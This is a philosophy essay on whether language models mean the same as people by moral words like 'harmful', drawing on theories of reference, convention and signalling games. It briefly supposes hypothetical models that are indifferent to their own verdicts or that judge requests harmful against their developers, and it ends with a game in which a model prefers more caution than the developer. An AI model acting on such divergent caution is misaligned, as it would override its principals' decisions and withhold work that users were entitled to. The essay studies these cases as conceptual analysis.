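Many philosophers find Eugenie hard to believe in because she seems to want evil for its own sake. Bromwich finds it easier to imagine someone who, like Model B, is merely indifferent.

Hare replied that amoralists use moral words in "inverted commas". When the bully says that taunting is wrong, he means only that other people call it wrong. Similarly, B's remark might mean only that its developers call answering wrong. This reading fits some speakers well, but we can test whether it fits B. Suppose a user replies, "I know your developers call it wrong, but they're mistaken." If B had only been reporting its developers' opinion, it would have nothing to disagree with. If B instead defended its verdict by talking about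 poisoned neighbours, or sometimes told its developers that they were mistaken, Hare's reading would seem not to fit B.

Michael Smith makes an exception for people like the depressed mother. On his version of internalism, a moral judgement brings motivation if other things are equal, and in depression they aren't. He doesn't extend this exception to amoralists, who he thinks try to make moral judgements and fail. A language model might have something comparable to the mother's condition if it normally avoided what it called wrong but a user's instructions temporarily stopped it from doing so. The exception doesn't cover B, because its indifference is permanent and isn't caused by any interference.

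Motivational externalists, who deny that moral judgement must bring any motivation, think neither reply is good enough. As Bromwich reports, they complain that Hare doesn't take the amoralist seriously, and that Smith needs to give a reason for thinking that nobody can master moral words without being motivated. If Smith allows that the mother understands "wrong" perfectly well without any motivation, he has to explain why the bully can't.

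Bromwich's own reply is that externalists are too quick to assume that amoralists must understand "wrong" if they apply it to the right things. She borrows a counterexample from Burge. A man she calls Albert can reliably pick out sofas, but he has come to believe that they are really works of art or religious objects and that most of them would collapse if anyone sat on them. Bromwich concludes that someone can apply a word correctly without understanding it, so correct verdicts don't prove that the amoralist understands "wrong".

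Bromwich is right that correct verdicts don't prove understanding. But Albert rejects something central that everyone else believes about sofas, and an amoralist needn't reject anything comparable about wrongness. She acknowledges this difference and says she is using Albert only to challenge the externalist's assumption. The example raises a further difficulty if the question is about meaning, because Albert still seems to mean sofa by "sofa", even if he doesn't fully understand the word. His theory is wildly wrong only because it's about sofas. If he meant something else by the word, he might not be wrong at all. In the same way, B might lack some of the understanding that caring about wrongness would bring, yet still mean wrong by "wrong".

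Other internalists hold that a word counts as a moral word only if the people who use it generally tend to act on it, though any one of them may be indifferent. Promising seems to work like this. I can make a promise I don't intend to keep, but only because enough people keep theirs. This view seems more plausible than one that requires every speaker to be motivated, because it explains why a community of amoralists would be so puzzling while still allowing for an indifferent individual like the bully. Models A, B and C can then mean wrong by "wrong" if they count as users of our word, even though B is indifferent. D is harder to account for, because it has the right motivation but belongs to no community when it gives its first reply.

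An expressivist could allow that B uses "wrong" with its ordinary meaning but is always insincere. Someone can say "I'm sorry" without being sorry, and the words still express regret, because English speakers conventionally use them for that. Similarly, B would know how to use "wrong" without ever having the state of mind it expresses. Expressivism handles C well, because if C opposes giving the climbing advice and the developers favour it, their attitudes conflict even if their standards are quite different. D has the attitudes but no conventions for expressing them, unless its own settled habits count.

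In *Meta-ethics and AI*, Lu (2026) proposes three conditions for an AI system to have an ethics of its own, rather than one its designers imposed: moral reasoning, moral intentions, and the ability to reflect on and revise its own moral framework. Lu argues that the second condition doesn't assume internalism, because an intention is a plan-like commitment to act for a moral reason, whereas motivation consists of desires and drives. An AI could therefore intend to do what is right without desiring to, and an externalist could accept that a system needs such intentions to have its own ethics while denying that moral judgements produce them.

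Lu seems right that requiring moral intentions doesn't presuppose internalism, because we can require a system to have both moral judgements and moral intentions while accepting that it could have the judgements without the intentions. But the distinction between intention and desire doesn't help Model B, which has no commitment to acting on its judgements either. If a model's motivation is just a standing tendency to act in line with its judgements, as it is throughout the discussion of Models A to D, an AI that reliably carried out its moral intentions would already be motivated.

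Lu also argues that current language models lack moral intentions because their refusals result from constraints that other people imposed. By that standard, even Model A might lack them, since it got its tendencies from training. That would be a reason to doubt that A's ethics is its own, but it wouldn't show that A means something different by "wrong".

### Whether guiding action can fix what a word refers to

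Referential Normativity would make it much easier for very different speakers to talk about the same thing. Schroeter and Schroeter note that even humans and intelligent spiders could contradict each other about what is right, provided that each species had a word with the same normative role. They wouldn't need to agree about any particular act. On this view, if Model A's word "wrong" has the same role as its developers' word, the two words refer to the same property. The same is true of Model C's word, however many disagreements it has. It is also true of Model D's word if D's own dispositions are enough to give the word that role, though Eklund defines normative roles as ones that words have by convention.

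Model B's word lacks the role, but it might still have the same reference. Referential Normativity implies that sharing a role is enough for sharing a reference, not that it is necessary. Eklund imagines Martians who introduce a word, "thgir", for whatever property the human word "right" stands for. They take a purely scientific interest in which acts are thgir, and never use the word to recommend anything. "Thgir" refers to rightness, but Eklund thinks it doesn't express a normative concept. B's "wrong" could be like that. B and a user who said that answering was fine would then contradict each other, although only the user's word would have a role in guiding action.

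It is hard to explain how a word's role could determine what it refers to. Schroeter and Schroeter describe a glutton whose whole life revolves around pizza. The word "pizza" guides his choices, plans and emotions as powerfully as "right" guides anyone else's, but it still refers to pizza. If he lost his appetite, he would go on calling the same things pizza. They suggest that a word's role might matter more for someone who would change what she called right whenever her priorities changed. If developers removed a language model's tendency to avoid dangerous requests, would it stop calling them harmful, or would it become like Model B?

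To avoid disputes about such dispositions, Schroeter and Schroeter invent a predicate, "N", with only one rule. People may accept that an act is N only if they have, or go on to have, a certain pattern of deliberation, motivation, choice and emotion towards it. There's no rule about which acts are N. The Schroeters then ask what content an interpreter should assign to the word.

On this view, any acceptable account of what "N" means must help to explain how speakers reason and act, and must set a standard for judging whether they are right that isn't arbitrary, given how they use the word. The proposal that "N" refers to maximising happiness is arbitrary, because nothing in the rule for using "N" favours that property over any other. It also isn't needed to explain what speakers do with "N", since a purely expressive content would explain this just as well without attributing any property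 to the act.

Schroeter and Schroeter try to rescue the proposal by adding two more rules. Speakers must use "N" in logical arguments as they use ordinary descriptive words, and they must keep track of what is N over time, applying what they've learned to new cases and removing inconsistencies. "N" would then at least look like a word for some stable feature of the world, but the rules don't determine which feature. Anne applies it only to selfless charity, Beth to wanton cruelty, Chris to satisfying one's current whims and Doug to eating pizza. Each lives in an isolated community that broadly agrees with them, and all four follow all the rules.

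If Referential Normativity is true, all four are talking about the same property. Maximising happiness might help explain what Anne says and does, but it's useless for understanding Beth or Doug. Doug might insist that they're all talking about pizza consumption, but the other three would have no reason to accept this. Schroeter and Schroeter conclude that the rules can't single out one property for everybody.

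Robbie Williams has tried to fill the gap with facts about what it is rational to do. Suppose the rule for "wrong" is to blame people for acts you judge wrong, and that it is in fact rational to blame people only for violating Kant's categorical imperative. Then an interpreter who wants to make sense of Doug's practice of blaming should take his word "wrong" to refer to violations of the categorical imperative, even if Doug thinks only refusing pizza is wrong. Schroeter and Schroeter object that this works only if the interpreter treats the way Doug decides what is wrong as irrelevant to what he means. They think this requires very strong assumptions about what linguistic competence involves. Williams's proposal also requires objective facts about what deserves blame, and many philosophers would dispute that there are any.

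Even if Williams were right, the result might not apply to language models. Eklund points out that on a thesis like Williams's, a tiny difference in a word's role could change its reference. People respond to what they call wrong with blame, resentment and guilt. If those responses are part of the word's role, then "wrong" would have a different role for a model that merely avoided what it called wrong, and Referential Normativity wouldn't guarantee that the model was talking about the same thing as people are.

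Schroeter and Schroeter seem to have a strong argument against the claim that guiding action is enough to fix a word's reference. If a language model steered away from everything it called harmful but used the word only for requests more than 200 words long, its caution would give us no reason to think it was talking about harm. But the argument leaves open whether guiding action is one of several things a moral word needs. Eklund mentions Billy Dunaway's more modest thesis that two communities can disagree substantively if their words have the same role and the communities differ at most in their theories about what the words apply to. This thesis would let Model C and its developers disagree about the climbing advice, but it wouldn't guarantee that their words refer to the same property.

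## The case that connection to a shared practice is what matters

People who disagree about harm rarely have exactly the same criteria for it, and using a word to guide action doesn't seem to be enough to fix what the word refers to. On both proposals, what a speaker means depends on facts about that speaker alone. Schroeter and Schroeter instead think that two people mean the same thing by "harmful" mainly because of how their uses of the word are connected. They compare sharing a concept to belonging to the same family. Cousins are cousins because they are related, even if they look nothing alike and a stranger looks exactly like one of them.

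Schroeter, Schroeter and Toh (2020), in *A New Interpretivist Metasemantics for Fundamental Legal Disagreements*, illustrate the idea with a conversation. One person says that Ruth Crawford Seeger was the most important American composer of the twentieth century, another says that she wasn't, and a third asks who she is. The third person may know nothing about Crawford Seeger except that the others have just mentioned her. He is asking about the same woman because his "she" refers back to their remarks, not because he shares their idea of her. In a different conversation, the same question would have been about somebody else. Schroeter and colleagues think something similar holds for all stable concepts, including moral and legal ones.

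### Why it seems obvious that we mean the same thing

The account starts from apparent de jure sameness, the impression that two thoughts are obviously about the same thing. Suppose a developer thinks, "This request is harmful. If a request is harmful, we should decline it. So we should decline this one." According to Schroeter and Schroeter, the impression that she is thinking about harm throughout has three marks:

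- Obviousness: she automatically treats the thoughts as being about the same thing. She doesn't have to work it out, and the question doesn't even arise.
- Rational incontrovertibility: while she is thinking about the request, she can't coherently imagine a situation in which what is harmful isn't harmful.
- Epistemic basicness: her confidence that harm is harm doesn't rest on evidence, and no discovery about harm could strengthen it.

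Now suppose she is told that the requests she calls harmful are exactly those a colleague files under "red". She could reasonably doubt this and would want to see the files. The Schroeters call this an appearance of merely de facto sameness.

The impression of de jure sameness can be mistaken, and it disappears if the developer stops thinking about the request and asks whether she used "harmful" in the same sense both times. Schroeter and Schroeter, in *Concepts as shared regulative ideals*, suggest that unconscious mental mechanisms produce this impression. Their metaphor is a mental file that holds together a person's beliefs, memories and habits of judgement about a single topic.

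Two thoughts can belong in different files even if they describe their topics in the same way. Schroeter and colleagues imagine a man who often sees a flamboyantly dressed woman on his tram and speculates about her life. He also imagines that she has an identical twin who dresses the same way. Some of his thoughts are about the woman and others about the imaginary twin, although the descriptions match. The thoughts about the woman seem to differ from the others because they are causally linked to his seeing her.

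Something similar seems to happen when people talk. Bert, the patient who thinks he has arthritis in his thigh, hears his doctor say that arthritis is a disease of the joints, and then hears his guru say that doctors aren't experts on arthritis. He immediately takes both to be talking about the condition he is worried about. On the matching model, he would have to be detecting that their reference-fixing criteria match his, including each person's dispositions to defer to some people and not others. Schroeter and Schroeter find it implausible that Bert detects a match in anything so abstract. They think it more likely that his mind directly links what he hears to what he already thinks about arthritis.

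### From linked uses to a shared meaning

The Schroeters call any theory of this type a binding model, and their connectedness model is one version. In its simplest form, a binding model holds that two uses of a word express the same concept if and only if they stand in a certain causal-historical relation, R. (Like the matching model, it sets aside words such as "here".)

R has to link one person's uses of a word over time, and different people's uses of it. If the developer decided last year that phishing emails are harmful and still believes it, her belief links her use of "harmful" today to her use last year. When she talks to a colleague, their conversation links his use to hers. Chains of such links connect her to people she has never met, including speakers in the past. The Schroeters call the whole network a representational tradition.

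This explains how uses belong together, but not what they are about. Each person's own understanding of harm can't settle that, because people who understand it very differently are supposed to share the concept, and with it the content. The Schroeters rely instead on a principle they call metasemantic coordination. By default, an interpreter should assign a content to the whole tradition, and each use inherits that content. So the developer's own opinions don't have to determine what her word "harmful" refers to. This seems to respect the linking constraint, on which only facts that figure in the conditions for competence can fix a word's content. Here the content is fixed by facts about the tradition, and belonging to the tradition is one of those conditions.

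Schroeter and Schroeter list several things that could help determine the tradition's content: how people in the tradition use the word and reason with it, what in their surroundings prompts them to use it, how the results of using it keep the practice going, and which practical and theoretical interests it serves. Saul Kripke's account of names, in which somebody first names a person and later speakers pass the name on, can't fully explain the content of "harmful", because presumably nobody ever pointed at harm and named it.

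Schroeter and colleagues adapt the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's account of interpretation. They propose that an interpreter should first ask which interests have done most to justify continuing the practice. The word's content is then whatever would best serve those interests, given the facts. For "gold", the main interest is in explaining how a certain kind of stuff behaves, so the word refers to a chemical element, even though people used it for centuries without knowing any chemistry.

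Schroeter and colleagues give a real example from American law. In 2010 a federal court in Virginia had to decide whether Somali men had committed piracy by firing on a US naval ship they had mistaken for a merchant ship. The statute adopts the definition in international law, which the Supreme Court had taken in 1820 to mean robbery at sea. One judge kept to the 1820 definition because he thought international law had not changed clearly enough to give defendants fair warning. In a nearly identical case, another judge at the same court decided that piracy now included armed attacks in which nobody stole anything. An appeals court later agreed with the second judge. Schroeter and colleagues think both judges cared about fair warning and about letting any country prosecute attacks at sea, but gave these interests different weights. On this account, the judges shared one concept of piracy and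 disagreed about how to interpret it.

### Is blunt medical advice harmful?

Suppose a man with advanced liver disease asks a language model whether he can go on drinking. The model tells him that if he does, he will probably die within two years. Two developers, Priya and Tom, review the reply. They agree that it will terrify him for weeks and make him more likely to stop drinking. Priya says the reply is harmful, because severe distress is a harm whatever good comes of it. Tom says it isn't, because it leaves the man better off. Neither would change their mind after ideal reflection.

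On the matching model, Priya and Tom have different concepts, so they may both be right. The connectedness model starts from the fact that each automatically takes the other to be talking about harm. Their uses of the word are connected through this conversation and through the many English speakers they learned it from. They also agree that poisoning, broken legs and fraud are harmful, and treat many of the same considerations as relevant. So there is a strong presumption that the word has the same content for both of them, and that content comes from the whole tradition rather than from either person's theory of harm.

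An interpreter would then ask why the word "harmful" has been worth having. If we mainly need it to identify what to protect people from, all things considered, perhaps something is harmful only if it leaves people worse off overall, and Tom is right. If we mainly need it to keep track of every bad effect that somebody may have to justify, perhaps Priya is right. But they can't both be right if "harmful" has a single content that settles the case. On this account, we can explain why they contradict each other without first deciding who is right.

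Schroeter and colleagues describe a closely parallel dispute between lawyers. A newspaper reports that a businessman has been helping the police investigate a mafia boss, and he sues for defamation. The newspaper's lawyer argues that a report is defamatory only if it lowers someone's reputation among right-thinking people. The businessman's lawyer replies that the harm to the businessman's reputation is what matters, and that in his social circle nothing is worse than being known as an informer. The two lawyers have different theories of defamation, but they are clearly arguing about the same thing.

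"Harmful" may be less straightforward than "defamation", because its meaning might depend on context. Schroeter and Schroeter restrict their full account to concepts with one stable content, which excludes words like "tall". If Priya meant "harmful in the short term" and Tom meant "harmful overall", they could add those words and stop arguing. The account has a disagreement to explain only if they keep arguing, for instance because Priya thinks a reply can be harmful overall even if the patient ends up healthier.

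Policies can also create a second practice that uses the same word. Schroeter and colleagues note that "defamation" has an everyday meaning and a legal one, which lawyers are good at keeping apart. A company's policy might count damage to its reputation as harm. Whether this gives "harmful" a technical meaning probably depends on how the staff respond to objections. If a user complains that an embarrassing headline doesn't really harm anyone, and the staff think this is a reason to revise the policy, they still seem to be using the ordinary word. If they reply that the policy simply defines "harmful" that way, they have probably started a separate practice.

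A more serious difficulty is that deciding which interests matter most is partly a moral question. Someone who thinks people should be free to take risks and someone who thinks people need protecting from themselves will probably disagree about the point of calling things harmful. The Schroeters accept this. They don't offer an algorithm for interpretation, and they think people normally work out what they have been talking about through open-ended argument about the point of a practice.

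The Schroeters also think that the correct interpretation must be one that participants in the practice could justify to each other. This seems to bring back a version of the convergence problem. If people's ideal reflections led them to irreconcilable views about the point of calling things harmful, there might be no interpretation that they could all justify. Priya and Tom might then be talking past each other, or using a word with no determinate content. But the connectedness model still has an advantage over the matching model. The Schroeters require only that people's standards for correcting themselves be reliable, not infallible, so Tom could remain mistaken after ideal reflection and still share Priya's concept, which the matching model doesn't allow.

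### When a word changes its reference

A connection to earlier speakers doesn't always preserve a word's reference. The philosopher Gareth Evans gives the example of "Madagascar", which was originally a name for part of the African mainland. Marco Polo mistook it for the name of a large island off the coast, and other speakers adopted his usage. Each speaker thought they were using the name for the same place as the people they had learned it from, but it now refers to the island.

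In the Madagascar case, the simple binding model implies that medieval Africans and modern geographers share a concept, which is wrong because they refer to different places. Schroeter and Schroeter therefore qualify the model so that two uses express the same concept if and only if they stand in relation R and nothing defeats the presumption that they refer to the same thing. The early speakers were gathering information about the mainland and the later ones about the island, so it makes more sense for an interpreter to divide the tradition into two parts than to look for one place that suits all the speakers.

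Moral words could shift in the same way. Imagine a company whose developers at first call requests harmful if they would lead to injury or fraud. Over twenty years, examples of lawsuits replace examples of injury in the staff handbook. Eventually the staff use "harmful" only to track legal risk and don't care whether anyone gets hurt. The word's reference has probably changed, even though nobody decided to change it. But if the staff still used the word to protect people and wrongly believed that every injury leads to a lawsuit, they would probably still be talking about harm and making many mistakes about it.

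An unnoticed shift can also make bad reasoning look valid. The Schroeters discuss Peter, who once saw the singer Pavarotti floating in a lake. Someone later moves Peter, without his knowledge, to a duplicate planet. Years afterwards he sees the duplicate Pavarotti floating in a hotel pool and concludes that Pavarotti is floating again. On their account, Peter's memory is about one man and his new belief is about another, so his conclusion doesn't follow, and he can't discover this by thinking harder. Similarly, a new employee might reason badly through no fault of her own if she combined a rule from the company's first handbook with her own judgement that a request was "harmful".

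Many philosophers resist this result because they think people must be able to tell whether they are using the same concept twice in one piece of reasoning. François Recanati and Simon Prosser avoid it by holding that the content of Peter's old memory changes after the move, which makes his reasoning valid. Schroeter and Schroeter object that the memory would then lose its connection to its evidence, because Peter formed it by looking at the original Pavarotti. They concede that the rival view may better explain how Peter reasons at a given moment, but they aim to say what standard he should hold his thoughts to over time.

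Gradual change causes a further problem. Sameness of concept ought to be transitive, which means that if one use expresses the same concept as a second, and the second expresses the same concept as a third, then the first and third express the same concept too. Let P(t) mean that the company's word "harmful" still refers to harm in year t. The Schroeters' version of the ancient puzzle about how many grains make a heap would then run as follows:

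P(1)

For every t, if P(t), then P(t + 1)

Therefore, P(t) for every t

The second premise seems true because so little changes from one year to the next. But the conclusion is false, because by the twentieth year the word refers to legal risk.

The Schroeters reply that concepts with sharp boundaries are an idealisation. Physicists use the ideal gas law, which treats molecules as points that don't interact, although they know real molecules aren't like that. The simplification lets them see a pattern that holds in most conditions. Similarly, treating concepts as sharply divided helps people collect information and reason together, even though there are periods when nothing settles which concept a speaker is using. The sensible course is to avoid inferences that span such a period. The Schroeters add that the matching model has boundary problems too, since people's habits of judgement vary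 by degrees.

This reply is convincing if borderline cases are rare, as the Schroeters think. That is easy to believe for "Pavarotti", because there is normally only one famous singer to keep track of, but less obvious for "harmful". If people have always used "harmful" partly to protect others and partly to assign blame, and these interests favour slightly different contents, much of the word's history might be a borderline case.

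### A duplicate community with no connection to ours

If a distant planet exactly duplicated Earth by coincidence, its inhabitants would argue about poisonous gas, consent and climbing without ropes, using a word that sounds just like "harmful". No causal chain would connect them to us, so on any binding model they would share none of our concepts. Schroeter and Schroeter accept the same conclusion about swampman, the philosopher Donald Davidson's imagined creature that is physically just like a person but has no human history.

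Many people will find this hard to believe, since the isolated communities in Hare's story and on Moral Twin Earth seem able to disagree with outsiders about morality. Schroeter and colleagues regard the verdict as a drawback, but accept it in order to explain how people with very different opinions can share a concept. The Schroeters point out that the matching model also conflicts with common sense, because it implies that Putnam and the tree experts have different concepts of elms.

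This consequence may be less serious than it looks. People can share a content without sharing a concept, as with "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus". The duplicates' practice serves the same interests as ours in the same conditions, so an interpreter would presumably assign their word "harmful" the same content as ours. If they said that climbing advice was harmful and we said that it wasn't, we couldn't both be right. We would lack only the guarantee of shared content that comes with belonging to one practice. Once we and the duplicates were in contact and took each other to be talking about harm, our traditions would begin to merge.

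### How little a speaker can understand

If sharing a concept depends mostly on connection to a shared practice, it may seem too easy. The person who asked who Ruth Crawford Seeger was knew almost nothing about her, yet he was talking about her. Does someone who overhears the word "harmful" and repeats it also express the concept of harm?

The Schroeters want sharing a concept to be easy. Schroeter and colleagues compare it to having an entry ticket to a discussion, which is much less demanding than being good at the discussion. But a participant has to store what they learn under the word, apply it to new cases and treat other people's remarks as relevant. A parrot that has learned to say "harmful" from its owner is causally connected to English speakers but doesn't qualify, because it presumably doesn't use the word to keep track of anything. According to Schroeter and Schroeter, competence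 should also put a speaker in a position to get closer to the truth about what they are thinking of, given relevant information and ideal reflection.

A speaker can know many facts and still not be fully competent with a concept if they don't connect those facts. In an example from Kripke, Peter hears about a pianist called Paderewski and a politician called Paderewski, and doesn't realise they are the same man. The Schroeters think he isn't fully competent with the public concept, because he doesn't see that what he learns about the pianist bears on what he believes about the politician. They leave open exactly what competence requires. A comparable failure with "harmful" might be treating what doctors call harmful and what lawyers call harmful as separate topics, and never noticing that a fact about one could matter to the other.

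Knowing very little is also different from having a conception that clashes with everyone else's. Schroeter and colleagues continue the conversation about Crawford Seeger with a fourth person, who says that his grandmother took piano lessons from her, and a fifth, who says that his uncle saw her playing drums for the Velvet Underground. The fifth person knows more than the one who asked who she was, and his remark is connected to the others, but what he knows and says is about Moe Tucker, the band's drummer, rather than the composer.

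Schroeter and colleagues therefore require congruence as well as connectedness, meaning that speakers' understandings must be similar enough for a single interpretation to cover them all. Someone can share the concept of moral rightness and still deny that we ought to rescue a drowning toddler, or even that cruelty is wrong, as long as enough of the rest of their moral thinking overlaps with ours. But if someone thought that counting blades of grass was the only right action, and no argument about human welfare made any difference to them, we would probably conclude that they lacked our concept.

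The account doesn't require a speaker to keep any particular beliefs, and it sets no maximum number of disagreements. This makes it flexible, but it also makes it hard to know when divergence defeats the presumption. Schroeter and Schroeter acknowledge the related challenge of explaining when the presumption fails without falling back on the idea that each use gets its content independently.

The Schroeters can meet this challenge more easily in some cases than in others. The man who mentions the Velvet Underground got his information from his uncle, so his remark is also connected to a tradition about Moe Tucker. An interpreter can assign the remark to that tradition without supposing that his own idea of the woman determines whom he is talking about. But the grass-counter belongs to no second tradition. If we say that he lacks our concept simply because his opinions are so strange, his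 individual understanding seems to help determine whether he shares our concept, a role the Schroeters wanted to give to the practice. They could reply that his understanding only disqualifies him from inheriting our content and doesn't give his word a content of its own, but they would still need to explain why it disqualifies him.

### Whether Models A to D share the concept

All these verdicts assume that a language model can stand in relation R at all, which is a separate question.

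If Models A, B and C can stand in R, their training connects them to the people who wrote the text and to the developers who use the same word. Model A then shares its developers' concept, and would still share it if it disagreed with them about case 101. Its perfect score is good evidence of congruence, but the account requires far less agreement than that.

Model B shares the concept too. Schroeter and colleagues think that a person could give up any one assumption about a topic, or even a deep-seated motivational disposition, and still be thinking about that topic. B's indifference is one difference in an otherwise very similar pattern of use. The point of calling things harmful may well be to protect people, but B can inherit the content of that practice without sharing its purpose.

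That would change if standing in R required some motivation, but nothing in the Schroeters' account of files and conversations suggests that it does. Their theory leaves open whether the content of a moral word is a property or an attitude. In *Keeping track of what's right*, Schroeter and Schroeter (2018) argue separately that ordinary judgements about core normative topics purport to attribute stable, objective properties. If they are right, and judgements that something is harmful are among these, B can attribute the property as well as A can.

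The account applies most naturally to Model C. C agrees with the developers on 85 cases and disagrees on 15, and it treats the comparison with motorcycles as relevant to what is harmful, so its understanding is far less aberrant than the grass-counter's. When C calls the climbing advice harmful and the developers say it isn't, they contradict each other, even if neither would ever give way.

Model D matches Model A in every disposition but doesn't share the concept, because nothing connects D to anyone who has it. D even lacks what the duplicate community has, which is its own history of using the word for certain purposes. But D might join the practice with its first reply. If a user asks D whether some advice is harmful and D answers that it is, the answer picks up the user's word, much as "who is she?" picked up a name in the conversation about Crawford Seeger. The clearest case of an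 unshared concept would be D calling a request harmful before anyone has used the word in talking to it.

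## The case that stable coordination is enough

In an afternoon's conversation, Model D would use "harmful" exactly as Model A does. Yet on the connectedness view, Model D lacks our concept of harm until somebody uses the word in talking to it. Anyone who finds this odd may prefer the simpler coordination view, on which a model is competent with "harmful" if its use of the word, its responses to correction and its inferences reliably fit those of users and developers, whatever produces the fit.

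Suppose a parent asks a language model whether iron tablets are harmful, and it says that they aren't at the normal dose. The parent explains that a toddler has just swallowed a handful. The model replies that this could be very harmful and that the parent should get medical help at once. It has applied the word as the parent would, changed its answer when the parent clarified the question, and inferred from the danger that the child needs urgent help. If it does this reliably, a coordination theorist sees no further question about whether it means harmful by "harmful".

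### Conventions and inferences

The philosopher David Lewis explained how people could coordinate on what words mean without ever having agreed on it. His 1969 account of convention is arguably still the received view, according to *Convention for One* (2026). It starts from coordination problems, such as that of two friends who want to have dinner together and don't mind whether they meet at Luigi's or Fabio's. If they always meet at Luigi's, each has a reason to keep going there as long as the other does.

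The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) gives Lewis's definition. A regularity in how the members of a group behave in a recurring situation is a convention if it is true, and common knowledge among them, that:

- everyone follows it;
- everyone expects everyone else to follow it;
- everyone has approximately the same preferences about all possible combinations of actions;
- everyone prefers that everyone follow it, provided that at least all but one do;
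- there is an incompatible regularity that everyone would prefer everyone to follow, provided that at least all but one did.

Something is common knowledge, roughly, when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Conventions are also arbitrary. English speakers could have used "harmless" for poisons and "harmful" for soup and communicated just as well.

Lewis thought that a group uses a particular language when it has a convention of truthfulness and trust in that language, as *Lewis on languages and language* (2009) reports. Speakers try to say only what is true in the language, and hearers rely on them to do so. Lecture notes from MIT add that a common interest in communication sustains this convention.

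The coordination view keeps Lewis's idea that speakers' behaviour has to fit together, but drops most of the mental states he required of them. A language model probably doesn't have layers of knowledge about what its users know. People may not need all of these mental states either. Tyler Burge imagined an isolated society whose religion teaches that its language is the only possible one. Its members don't know that any alternative exists, but their words still seem to have their meanings by convention. Lewis's condition about preferences is harder to set aside, because it implies that a convention needs some shared motivation.

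The other main source of the coordination view is pragmatism about meaning, which explains what words mean by how people reason with them and hold each other to what they say. Leighton's *Do LLMs Speak?* applies ideas from the pragmatists Robert Brandom and Huw Price to language models. Price distinguishes two kinds of representation. A fuel gauge represents the level of petrol because the needle moves with it. A claim can also represent something because of its place in a network of inferences. For example, "These tablets are harmful to toddlers" supports "keep them out of reach" and conflicts with "toddlers can safely eat them".

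Leighton thinks language models' outputs clearly have a place in such networks. In one of his examples, a user asks what Paris is known for, the model mentions the Louvre, and the user says he meant Paris, Texas. The model apologises and describes the Texan town. Leighton calls the abilities this takes (taking up what someone says, repairing misunderstandings and accepting correction) the "functional coordination core" of language. He thinks they are enough for a model to take part in linguistic practice, but leaves open whether its words are also about the world, since theories of meaning differ on what that requires. On the coordination view, which goes further than Leighton does, a good enough fit is all that competence requires.

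### Responding to a norm without owning it

Leighton distinguishes responding to norms from owning them. A speaker responds to a norm if it tracks the norm and corrects itself when it goes wrong. To own the norm, the speaker must also recognise that the norm binds it, treat its claims as its own commitments and be accountable for them. Leighton thinks that current language models respond to norms but don't own them. If a user points out that Australia's capital is Canberra, not Sydney, the model will apologise and correct itself, but it may repeat the mistake if asked again in a new conversation.

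This example shows that a correction may not last, which matters if coordination has to be stable. It is weaker evidence about ownership, because a person with severe amnesia might repeat a mistake while taking full responsibility for everything she says. Leighton replies that giving a model a memory wouldn't be enough, since it could retrieve an old claim without feeling any pressure to reconcile it with a new one. He says the gap is conceptual and better training won't close it, which is hard to combine with his statement that his analysis concerns current systems and not what AI could ever do.

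Whether competence requires ownership is a separate question. Leighton points out that a two-year-old who says "want" and points at a biscuit communicates well, even though we wouldn't hold her to her word. Ownership seems more relevant to whether we can blame a speaker for a false claim than to what the claim means.

A critic could reply that meaning itself involves norms. Margaret Gilbert similarly objects to Lewis that a convention concerns how people should behave, yet people could satisfy his definition without thinking that anyone should do anything. Likewise, a model that called poison harmless would be making a mistake, not just departing from how others use the word. The coordination theorist can say that users and developers supply the norm by treating such answers as mistakes, and that the model only has to respond to that norm. This reply is plausible, but it makes the model's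 competence depend on people who do more than coordinate.

### Fit now, or a shared history

On the coordination view, what matters is how well speakers' uses fit together now and will continue to fit together. This sense of "coordination" differs from the one in the Schroeters' principle of metasemantic coordination, which assigns a single content to a whole tradition. On the connectedness model, a history linking speakers' uses matters instead, along with a presumption that those uses have one topic.

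A speaker can share our concept without using the word as we do. A physician from 1750 who arrived in a modern hospital might insist that bleeding a feverish patient is harmless, and clinical trials might not persuade him because he had never heard of them. An unbroken chain of English speakers connects him to us, so on the connectedness model he probably shares our concept and is badly mistaken. But his use of "harmless", his inferences and his responses to correction fit ours poorly. A coordination theorist has to say either that he isn't competent with the word or that he is competent because he would come to agree with us after enough explanation.

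Jackman argues in *Convention and Language* that Lewis's account requires speakers to be "conceptually autonomous", and so can't accommodate how we interpret people when we assume they share our language. When Bert says he has arthritis in his thigh, we take him to have a false belief about arthritis, even though his use of the word doesn't fit his doctor's. The coordination view can explain this if Bert's readiness to accept correction counts as part of the fit. It would have more trouble with a patient who misused the word in the same way but would never accept a doctor's correction.

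### A signalling game

Lewis also used simple games to show how a signal could acquire a meaning. Suppose one request in ten is harmful. A language model sees each request and labels it "harmful" or "benign". The developer sees only the label, and then declines or answers the request. The model and the developer each get 1 point if the developer declines a harmful request or answers a harmless one, and 0 otherwise.

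| What the model does | What the developer does | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Labels harmful requests "harmful" and the rest "benign" | Declines requests labelled "harmful" | 1 |
| Swaps the two labels | Declines requests labelled "benign" | 1 |
| Labels everything "benign" | Answers everything | 0.9 |

Swapping the labels works just as well if the developer knows about it, so the link between a label and what it stands for is arbitrary, as Lewis's definition requires. In the last arrangement, the label carries no information, but the pair still score 0.9. They can get stuck there, because the model gains nothing by making the labels informative if the developer ignores them, and the developer has no reason to use the labels while they are uninformative.

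The high score for saying nothing useful makes raw agreement a poor measure of coordination. Suppose the model catches a share h of the harmful requests and wrongly flags a share f of the harmless ones. A developer who follows its labels will score

0.1h + 0.9(1 − f)

on average. This is more than 0.9 only if h is more than nine times f. A model that catches 80% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones gives the developer real information, but following its labels scores 0.89, so the developer would do slightly better to answer everything.

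A perfect score also doesn't settle what the labels mean. In this game, "harmful" might mean that the request is harmful, or it might just mean "decline this", because the two always go together. In ordinary conversation, they don't always go together. If a user asks whether it is harmful to leave a candle burning near the curtains, the answer is yes, but there's no reason to decline the question. So on the coordination view, how a model reasons with a word also matters.

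### When the model and the developer want different things

In Lewis's game the model and the developer always want the same result. Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out what happens to communication when they don't. Their model has a well-informed sender and a receiver who acts on the sender's message. The standard example translates easily. Let each request have a degree of harm, θ, anywhere from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. The language model knows θ and sends a message, and the developer then chooses a level of caution, a. The developer wants caution to match harm exactly, while the language model wants it to be higher by a fixed amount, the bias b. Their losses are:

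developer's loss = (θ − a)²

language model's loss = (θ + b − a)²

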